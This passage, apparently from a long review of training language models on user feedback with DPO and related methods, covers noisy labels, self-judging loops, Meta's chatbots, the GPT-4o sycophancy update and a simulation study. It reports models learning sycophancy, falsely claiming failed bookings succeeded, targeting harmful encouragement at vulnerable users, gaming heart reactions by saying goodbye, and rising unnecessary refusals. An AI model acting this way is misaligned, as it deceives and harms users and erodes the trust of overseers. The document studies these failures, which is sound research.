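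Experiments show that using AI can change what people want from it, though none included a training loop. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. After five minutes, 70.1% of the AI group would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, but it did not rise among those assigned to impersonal topics.

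A model's appeal to users can also fade. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted Llama 3.1 70B to be either warm and friendly or cold and formal, then had about 2,000 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the formal versions more engaging. People who used the friendly versions still felt sadder when conversations ended. Comparisons collected on the first day would have overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness, and DPO can train that friendliness into a model. In *PRISM-X*, the models trained on people's ratings showed more relationship-seeking behaviour towards users than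 the others did.

The formal versions became more engaging without retraining. A developer who saw the same rise after several rounds of DPO might wrongly credit the training. *Tailored to you* (2026) similarly found that when 992 people received advice from AI models over five days, several changes in how they related to AI came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised.

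### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. More data about Alice would not settle which request the assistant should follow. The researchers compare eight possible goals for such cases and find a weakness in each:

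| Goal | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the user at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Satisfy the user as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Satisfy the user as they were at the start | Prevents people from changing their minds |
| Follow how the user would have changed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views |
| Satisfy the user at each moment without influencing them | May allow little more than doing nothing |
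| Consider only the immediate reaction | Can still reward harmful influence, as with clickbait |
| Choose one version of the user as the correct one | Somebody has to decide which |
| Act only if every version of the user would be at least as well off | May rule out all action when the versions disagree |

Discounting old comparisons gives priority to the user's most recent preferences. That is reasonable for a programmer who no longer needs explanations, but in Bob's case it would erase the evidence of what he wanted before the system changed him. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best policy will work everywhere. They are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

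## When the feedback itself is wrong

Unlike comparisons that have gone out of date, some are wrong from the start because the user slips, clicks on something other than what they want, does not know how the task turned out, or lies. More data helps with some of these problems and makes others worse.

| Problem | Example | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A user taps the wrong button | Settles which answer is ahead, but not how far |
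| Systematic bias | A user who wants honest criticism clicks on the flattering answer | Makes the wrong result more certain |
| Ignorance of the outcome | A customer thanks an assistant that cancelled the wrong booking | Adds more approved failures |
| Deliberate manipulation | A group of users reports preferences it does not hold | Helps only if they come from honest users |

### Random error and systematic bias

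Suppose 80 of 100 users prefer answer A to answer B, and each has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong one by accident. Of the 80, 16 choose B by mistake, and 4 of the other 20 choose A, so A gets 68 votes. In general, if p is the true share and ε the chance of a slip, the recorded share is

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Suppose users prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, but each recorded preference is flipped at random with probability ε = 0.2. The flips multiply A's margin above 50% by 1 − 2ε, reducing it from 30 percentage points to 18. The reward gap that DPO learns falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward.

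With beta at 0.1 and an even reference, the policy still gives A more than 99.9% of the time. The error has a larger effect when the preference is closer to even. A 55% preference becomes 53%, and the policy gives A 77% of the time instead of 88%. Collecting more votes would make the 53% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it back to 55%. More rounds wouldn't help either if the reference stays fixed. If the developer refreshes the reference every round, small leads compound, so random error only slows the policy's shift towards the preferred answer.

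Systematic bias in feedback can reverse the order of users' preferences. Suppose users ask for an opinion on a business plan and get one honest answer and one flattering answer. 70% prefer the honest answer, but 40% of those click on the flattering one because it is more pleasant to read. The other 30% all click on the flattering answer. The honest answer then gets only 42% of the clicks (0.7 × 0.6). With beta at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, the target policy gives the honest answer 4% of the time. If the clicks had matched users' preferences, it would give the honest answer more than 99.9% of the time.

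Collecting more clicks makes this worse. With 100 clicks, the honest answer still has about a 4% chance of winning a majority by luck, but with 1,000 the chance falls below one in a million. The mistake is also hard to undo in later rounds, because only 7% of the new policy's pairs would contain one answer of each kind.

### Robust DPO and the error rate it needs

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for random error by changing the loss. Write L(y_w, y_l) for the ordinary DPO loss when y_w is the preferred answer. Robust DPO replaces it with

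$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 0.2, each recorded vote counts as 1.33 votes for the chosen answer and minus 0.33 votes for the other. In the example with 68 votes for A and 32 for B, A's corrected total is 68 × 1.33 − 32 × 0.33 = 80, the true number. An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. That makes the policy more cautious, but it moves the recorded 68% further from the true 80%, to 61%.

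The correction removes the shrinkage but requires more data. For a simplified policy, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with accurate labels. That is 2.8 times as many if 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are.

One test of robust DPO used the film-review task from the original DPO experiments, with 10,000 comparisons and 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 training steps, the reviews scored 0.99 out of 1 for positive sentiment with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels also reached 0.99.

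In that test the researchers knew the error rate because they had created the errors. A developer has to estimate it, and a wrong estimate distorts the result. If the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes 30%, the corrected preference for A is 95% instead of 80%. If they assume 10%, it is 72.5%. Small samples can also push the corrected share above 100%. If 9 out of 10 recorded votes favour A and the assumed error rate is 20%, the corrected share is 117%, and no finite reward gap minimises the loss.

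Nobody knows the true rate of wrong labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and kept 10%, which agreed best with held-out labels. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. The held-out labels presumably contain the same kinds of error, so this procedure can find a setting that works without establishing how many labels are wrong.

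Developers of a live product could estimate the error rate by showing some users the same pair of answers twice, some time apart. Users who have a firm preference but click the wrong answer at random 20% of the time will repeat their choice 68% of the time. But users drawn to a flattering tone will probably click on it both times, so this check misses systematic bias. Robust DPO would then make matters worse, because a 20% correction would lower the share of clicks for the honest answer from 42% to 37%.

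### When errors depend on the answers

Robust DPO assumes that users slip equally often on every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, consider this unrealistic, because long or difficult answers demand more attention and may cause more mistakes. Uneven error can change a ranking even if no pair's majority reverses. Suppose users compare a detailed guide, a short guide and a vague reply, and slip only when the detailed guide is one of the two:

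| Comparison | True preference for the first | Chance of a slip | Recorded preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed or short | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Detailed or vague | 90% | 20% | 74% |
| Short or vague | 85% | 0% | 85% |

If the three pairs are equally common, beta is 0.1 and the reference policy gives every response the same probability, DPO trained on accurate votes would produce the detailed guide 69% of the time and the short one 31%. With the recorded votes, it would produce the detailed guide 16% of the time and the short one 84%. Robust DPO set to the average error rate would not put the detailed guide back ahead, because it multiplies every win rate's distance from 50% by the same factor.

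Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate the chance that each comparison is mislabelled, using the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the policy, and the implicit rewards. A comparison counts for less as this chance rises towards 50%, and for nothing at 50%. Above 50%, it counts as a preference for the other answer. If the estimates are accurate, the policy learns what it would have learned from correct labels.

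User preferences are hard to estimate accurately from clicks alone. Honesty would get 42% of clicks if 70% of users preferred it and 70% of all clicks were wrong, but also if 42% preferred it and no clicks were wrong. Telling these cases apart requires either an assumption about when users err or outside information, such as what users say after acting on the advice.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means full trust in the comparison, 0.5 removes its effect, and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of comparisons that strongly contradict the resulting model, and repeats. When the researchers flipped between 10% and 30% of labels, the method's win rate did not fall as they flipped more, and it exceeded that of DPO trained on accurate labels.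 *PLC-DPO* (2026), a related method that also corrects individual labels, beat the other methods in its comparison at every flip rate from 5% to 30%.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on detecting errors from a single vote. If a vote is as likely to be flipped as not, even somebody who knew that 80% of users preferred A would be wrong at least 20% of the time about whether it was flipped. A vote for B could be a flipped vote for A or a sincere vote from the 20% who prefer B. Luo and colleagues' guarantee of finding every flip among 10,000 comparisons requires about 99.99% of users to prefer the same answer in every pair. Users rarely agree that much, so a method that reverses surprising votes will also reverse some sincere minority votes.

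The proof that the method recovers users' preferences also requires the first round of DPO to move the model in the right direction. In the business-plan example, that round moves it towards flattery, so the honest clicks would look like the mistakes, and the method might reverse them.

### Judges who find the task too hard

Random flips poorly imitate people judging work they don't understand, because their mistakes follow a pattern. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulates such mistakes by having a small language model supervise a larger one. In one test on school maths problems, Gemma 2B wrote flawed solutions, and Mistral 7B learned to imitate them. Mistral was then trained with several rounds of DPO on fresh solutions of its own, with a classifier built from Gemma choosing the better solution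 in each pair.

The researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to repair the solutions that the model imitates:

1. Split the solutions into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model write new solutions to the problems in the other half, so that it cannot repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the judge to choose between each old solution and its proposed replacement.
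4. Replace up to 15% of the solutions, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Train a new model from the original base model on the repaired set, and repeat.

The table gives accuracy on the maths test after each round:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
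| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

DPO lost accuracy every round, and robust DPO did slightly worse, as expected when the errors are not random. The researchers had already helped DPO in this test by keeping only the 15% of comparisons the classifier was most confident about. Without this filtering, its accuracy after one round was 32%. Label refinement also beat DPO when Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B on the same maths problems, and in tests on database queries and on a mix of ordinary and unsafe requests.

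The difficulty with DPO was choosing beta. When Ye and colleagues used perfect labels, DPO improved the model, and a smaller beta worked better. With the unreliable labels, a small beta let the policy learn the judge's mistakes, while a large beta kept the policy too close to a starting model that had already learned to imitate flawed solutions. Label refinement avoids this choice because each round trains from scratch.

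In a repeat of the test with people, online workers had one to two minutes to write an answer to each of 1,000 everyday instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute to compare each pair. Over two rounds with Llama 3 70B, label refinement improved the model more than DPO did. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a small beta, and improved slowly with a large one. The results resembled those of simulations with flawed demonstrations but good comparisons, so the workers were probably fairly reliable judges.

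The study is strong evidence against relying on DPO to fix a poorly trained starting model when the judges are also poor, but weaker evidence about a live assistant that starts out competent. Label refinement also needs a set of example answers to repair, and it still depends on the judge. Ye and colleagues expect the examples to improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. In the business-plan example, 58% of clicks favour the flattering answer, so refinement would tend to add that answer to the training set.

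Even accurate comparisons can do harm if both answers are poor. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, found that poor text in the dataset hurt DPO more than it hurt training with a reward model. They argue that the main damage comes from poor answers marked as preferred, because raising their probability takes probability away from good answers. Lowering the probability of one good answer does less damage, since many others remain. To limit the problem, they drop a comparison if a reward model scores the policy's own new answer above the preferred one.

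### A year of nightly training

Most of these experiments last a few rounds. Kongsilp ran the nightly loop described at the start 127 times. Most runs lasted two weeks, but some lasted up to a year. The assistants were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. They shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store, or handled customer-service requests in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer.

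The experiments compared five ways of judging which attempts to learn from. One used the true outcome, and another used the verdict that the simulated user meant to give, read without error. In two others, the assistant judged its own attempts, with the user's words in one and without them in the other. The fifth used the separate frozen model that reads the user's reaction, called the reader here. Only the true-outcome runs did not allow the retries that supply DPO's comparisons, so they trained by imitation alone.

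In the first experiment, the 0.6-billion-parameter assistant worked in WebShop for 14 days. Scores are out of 100 on 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on, averaged over up to five runs:

| Judge | Nightly training | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Imitation | 63 |
| User's intended verdict | Imitation and DPO | 42 |
| Assistant itself | Imitation and DPO | 27 |
| Assistant itself, with the user's words | Imitation and DPO | 23 |
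| None | None | 14 |

The assistants that judged themselves improved at first, reaching 55 by day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but every run's score had fallen by day 14. Five further runs with the user's words lasted a year. Their average score began at 15, peaked at 52 around day 6, was back to 15 after two weeks, and was 5 after a year. A single year-long run judged by the true outcome finished at 61. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the adapter, the small set of added weights that the nightly training changes, and scores declined with all of them.

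These scores mostly measure whether the assistant finishes a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks. After 14 days of training with feedback based on the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. The assistants whose scores fell to nearly zero had almost stopped buying. An assistant that already completes its tasks might learn or forget subtler skills at a different pace.

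### Polite thanks for failures

Kongsilp built three versions of the reader. The first learned from the satisfaction labels in one dataset of real conversations. The second learned from a larger model's labels, and the strict version first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result at all. If not, the assistant learns nothing from it. Five runs tested each version for 14 days:

| Reader | Simulated user | Scores on day 14 |
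|---|---|---|
| Labels from one dataset | Reacts plainly to the outcome | 6 in one run, 34–59 in four |
| Labels from a larger model | Sometimes polite, vague or silent | 0–3 in three runs, 55 and 57 in two |
| Strict version | Sometimes polite, vague or silent | 0 in one run, 53–60 in four |

Runs judged by the true outcome scored about 62 or 63 in all three experiments.

The three failed runs in the middle row broke down on the first night. In one case, a simulated shopper asked for men's loafers and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper still replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the highest score, so the assistant trained on the failed attempt as a good example. One to three such mistakes were enough to break a run, because the assistant had few other examples to learn from that night.

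On recorded reactions, the strict reader mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. But it recognised only 59% of the users' plain acceptances, down from 70%. A single misread give-up on the first night still ruined one of its five runs.

The other four held up for two weeks, then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. By then they did no better than the self-judging assistants, while the true-outcome runs still averaged 62. The examples from these four stayed mostly accurate, with only 2–10% failures, but the strict reader accepted about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the true-outcome runs. The shortage of examples is a plausible cause of the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this by limiting the true-outcome runs to two examples a day.

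### Customers who could not see the outcome

A shopper in WebShop knows what the assistant bought, but a customer in τ²-bench cannot see the database where the assistant changes bookings and orders. The strict reader interpreted these customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although the assistant had not completed the task.

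Before training, the larger model had completed 25% of the airline test tasks and 11% of the retail ones. Of the conversations the reader accepted, 20% were successes, so its selection was little better than chance. Interpreting the customers' thanks more accurately could not have fixed this, because the customers did not know what had happened.

The three runs with the larger model completed 23% of all test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Runs judged by the true outcome also fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their examples came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded more often. It got better at those and worse at telecom tasks, which it never practised. Because τ²-bench allows no second try, these runs produced no comparisons for DPO to train on, so the whole decline came from imitation. Thanks would be just as uninformative in comparisons built from them, but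 the experiment does not show how fast DPO would lower performance.

For such tasks, Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning an item or repeating a request. These signals arrive late and have their own biases, but they can reveal mistakes that users didn't notice at first, like a flight booked for the wrong day.

### How much the bad examples explain

Across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, those with a higher share of failures among their accepted examples tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, since an assistant that has stopped working can produce only failures. The first night is a cleaner test, because all the assistants start at a similar level. Of 20 runs with a reader, seven accepted a failure that night, and six of those finished with a score of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one finished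 below 28, and it had never accepted an example.

The study cannot separate DPO's effect from that of imitation. Unlike the rest, the true-outcome runs had a perfect judge, no retries and no DPO, and Kongsilp did not run the combinations that would isolate each factor. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp, the study's only author, designed the WebShop user. The strict reader's training instructions included an example almost identical to the reaction that had fooled the earlier version, so its success in WebShop is not an independent test. Most conditions had three to five runs, and larger models may judge their own work better. The results are still a good reason to monitor a loop for months, because both self-judging and the strict reader looked successful early on.

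### Deliberate manipulation

A loop that trains one model on everyone's feedback lets a few users influence the answers everyone else receives. Some may want to promote a product or an opinion, and others may want to do damage. Corrections for random error offer little protection because these users' choices are not random.

Developers can limit how much feedback they accept from each account and check that accounts belong to different people. They can also look for sudden or coordinated changes in feedback, and have trusted reviewers compare each new policy with the old one before release. If they keep earlier policies and record the source of every comparison, they can remove bad data later and retrain. These defences can also hurt honest users, because a small community with unusual tastes may look like a coordinated group. A person should therefore review the evidence before discarding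 its feedback.

Another approach is to remove labellers' incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other labellers report. A weaker version allows a small gain. A method that always obeyed the same labeller would be strategyproof, so the paper also measures how far the policy falls short of the best average result for all labellers. Strategyproof training would still count the preferences of somebody who sincerely wants the model to give harmful answers, so it cannot replace the other defences.

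## Training on users' approval: evidence from products and simulations

Even honest users whose reactions a developer reads correctly can lead a loop astray if they approve of answers that do them no good, like the job applicant who sincerely enjoys praise for the letter. Several companies have trained chatbots or coding tools on what users approve of, and one research group simulated the process. Only Meta's character chatbots used DPO, and only for part of their training:

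| Case | What the training rewarded | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's character chatbots | Answers that annotators found engaging | Imitation, then DPO, then online DPO or another reinforcement-learning loss |
| Meta's general assistant | Predicted heart reactions, helpfulness and safety | Repeatedly sampling four answers and training on the best |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs up and down, among other signals | Reinforcement learning |
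| The code editor Cursor | Accepted suggestions, kept edits | Reinforcement learning |
| Simulated users | Simulated ratings | Repeated rounds of KTO |

### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers wanted to increase engagement, which they measured by breadth (how regularly the average user engages at all) and depth (how much people use the product if they engage at least once). The first version came out in March 2024 and the fifteenth in March 2025, with a public launch after the seventh.

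Each round starts with conversations from the latest model. Trained annotators choose the more engaging of two answers. The developers train reward models on these choices, then train a new model from Llama 3.1 70B in three stages. The model first learns to imitate high-scoring answers. The developers then apply DPO using a small set of comparisons about safety, image generation and general skills, and treat this stage as a patch for urgent problems. The last stage, reinforcement learning on the reward models' scores, is the one aimed at engagement.

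For that stage, the developers first used online DPO, then switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and makes each more or less likely according to how its score compares with the group's average. With both methods, the preferences came mainly from annotators judging what would engage users. Users supplied the prompts, and the developers used their behaviour as the final test.

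In that test, randomly chosen users got the new version for a week while others kept the current one. The table also shows how often a reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's, with separate rates for prompts from the public and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
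| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The paper counts seven of these eight versions as improvements on both measures, but by its own estimates only six were, because version 8 lost a little breadth. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had gains on both measures that were clearly larger than chance. Some gains had little to do with preferences. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which accounted for a 1.7% rise in breadth. Version 10 let the model send pictures unprompted, which the developers call the main source of that version's gain.

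Two further experiments with live users each tested a single training choice. In one, the developers trained the same model either on prompts from conversations with the latest version or on prompts from conversations with older versions. Recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The current policy wrote the answers in both cases, so fresher answers do not explain the gain.

The other experiment compared the GRPO and online DPO losses, using the same starting model and data. GRPO produced 1.52% more breadth, probably because it uses the scores of all the sampled answers. Evidence from live users about online DPO is rare, but this result comes from one test of one product, and the developers say other design choices can matter more than the loss.

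### Version 12 and the limits that followed

Version 12 had the highest win rate yet on public prompts, 70.7%, as scored by the reward model. Among users, however, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that training had pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. An earlier warning sign was that the win rate on internal prompts had dropped to 43.7%.

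They now aim for win rates of about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a large gap between the two rates, as a sign of overfitting. The paper says that later versions kept to these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% on public prompts and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well. The gap between the two rates distinguishes the failed version better, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other. Only one version failed, though, so neither rule has been tested much.

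Reward models also went out of date quickly. The September 2024 model matched annotators' preferences in 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch of recorded conversations, but in 56–58% from the next three batches. In live chats between annotators and the characters, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%. Retraining on each new batch restored the accuracy. A loop that kept the September model until December would have been optimising for something close to noise in those live chats.

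### Was the process convergent?

*CharacterFlywheel* calls its development process "fundamentally stable and convergent". Its evidence is that measures such as tone, formatting and unnecessary refusals sometimes got worse but usually recovered within a few versions. On internal prompts, for example, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5, but had fallen to 15% by version 15.

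That shows that the developers could correct mistakes, but not that the policy converged. The policy was still changing, since two of the largest gains in engagement came in versions 13 and 14. Version 15 changed breadth very little, but so had version 12, just before a large improvement. There was also no fixed policy to converge to, because the developers kept changing the data, the loss and the product's features. When version 12 used too many emojis, they rewrote the annotators' guidelines and adjusted the training data, which the loop would not have done by itself.

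One of their experiments shows how a habit can persist from round to round even if the reward does not favour it. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could not affect the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. In a feedback loop, a previous version of the model wrote those turns.

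The process, which had people in charge, is therefore better described as "stable" than as "convergent". Even if it had fully converged, it would have settled on a policy optimised for engagement. The measures don't show whether talking to the characters more made users better off, or whether users would have chosen to do so on reflection.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta's general assistant offers a more direct test of training on approval. Han and colleagues started with Llama 3 70B and used three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and the chance of a heart reaction. In each training step, the policy wrote four answers, and the optimiser trained it on the best one, with a KL penalty. The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts:

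| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The researchers say their method largely maintained helpfulness and safety, which is fair for the moderate version but generous for the aggressive one.

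The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they leave, so messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy then began saying goodbye. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message.

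The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, because hearts are rare. Per million messages, the aggressive version received only about 280 more hearts and produced about 21,000 more messages containing "bye".

Some evidence suggests that hearts measure something worthwhile. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, after adjusting for how much they had used it at first. This does not prove that earning a heart makes anyone stay, because happier or keener users might both give more hearts and stay longer. Returning is also an imperfect sign that users benefit.

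The most visible effect of the training was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. A friendlier tone can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tuned models for warmth directly. Their error rate rose by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a false belief.

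### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on approval involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made it sycophantic, with answers geared to pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and nothing in its accounts suggests that DPO was responsible.

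OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

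OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one, beta is 0.1, and the reference model gives both equally often. The target policy is then honest 99% of the time. Now suppose three training changes each reduce that lead by 0.2. With only one change, the policy is still honest 95% of the time, so testing each change separately would show little harm. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and the policy is honest only 27% of the time.

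Before release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. This test compared thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage. Because it measured approval, it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response.

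By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring an earlier version of the model. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy. It also said it would block releases over behaviour problems even if user tests looked good, and let volunteers try some models earlier.

### What has emerged since

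Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the trial preferred the update and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it flattered people and prolonged conversations too readily. Staff who examined the update afterwards found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

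This account suggests that the promised focus on the long term may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Return visits are a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, yet users had also returned more often to the sycophantic version. People may come back to a model because it flatters them. A better measure would have to track something other than return visits, such as how a decision turned out.

The rollback, too, was only a partial remedy, because the late March version that OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this in a post about the last few updates. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. When a model is repeatedly updated on user feedback, returning to the previous policy removes a fault only if the latest update introduced it.

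GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer for people in distress. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and the goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The commercial pressure to train on approval therefore remained.

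Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight states filed lawsuits in October, citing sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. These are allegations, and OpenAI has described the April update as a mistake.

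### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users because it would be unethical to train a chatbot to exploit real vulnerable people. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO, the loss for training on ratings of single answers. In each round, they collected ratings of the latest policy's conversations and trained on the best- and worst-rated ones.

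The simulations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. In each, some users rewarded answers that were bad for them or untrue. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give those answers, although it had started with ordinary safety training. For instance, it encouraged harmful plans when the user wanted encouragement and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

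The personal-problems simulation produced a more worrying result when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful answers, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happens because preference training defines the best policy separately for each prompt, and a prompt often reveals something about the person who wrote it. The other 98% of users send different prompts, so their good judgement does not protect the 2%.

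Average ratings would not reveal this. If harmful encouragement raised approval from 50% to 90% among 2% of users and left it unchanged among the rest, overall approval would rise by 0.8 points, and a developer would probably count the update as a small success. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were little help either, since the model scored about the same on them before and after training with 2% vulnerable users.

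Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some simulations. In the booking simulation, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking.

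The study did not test DPO. The researchers argue that the fault lies in the feedback rather than the optimiser, and they got similar results in preliminary runs with a form of repeated imitation. Their argument should also apply to DPO, since its target policy depends on the prompt too. It is less certain that real users would reward the same behaviour, because a language model played the users and the researchers made some of them unrealistically easy to exploit. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which feedback training led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions, though the stakes were lower.

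Later work has looked more closely at sycophancy, the mildest of these behaviours, but researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, while a follow-up did not find it in OpenAI's untuned models. It also describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark on which 11 models endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. The ELEPHANT study found that preference datasets reward this kind of behaviour.

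*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on a reward increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. A developer can therefore check for this risk before training by sampling answers from the current policy and seeing which ones score best. The paper also derives a corrected training target, the policy closest to the usual target among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. To use it, a developer needs a reliable way to recognise sycophancy, and the simulations suggest that subtler manipulation would be harder to recognise.

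### Retraining every few hours on programmers' behaviour

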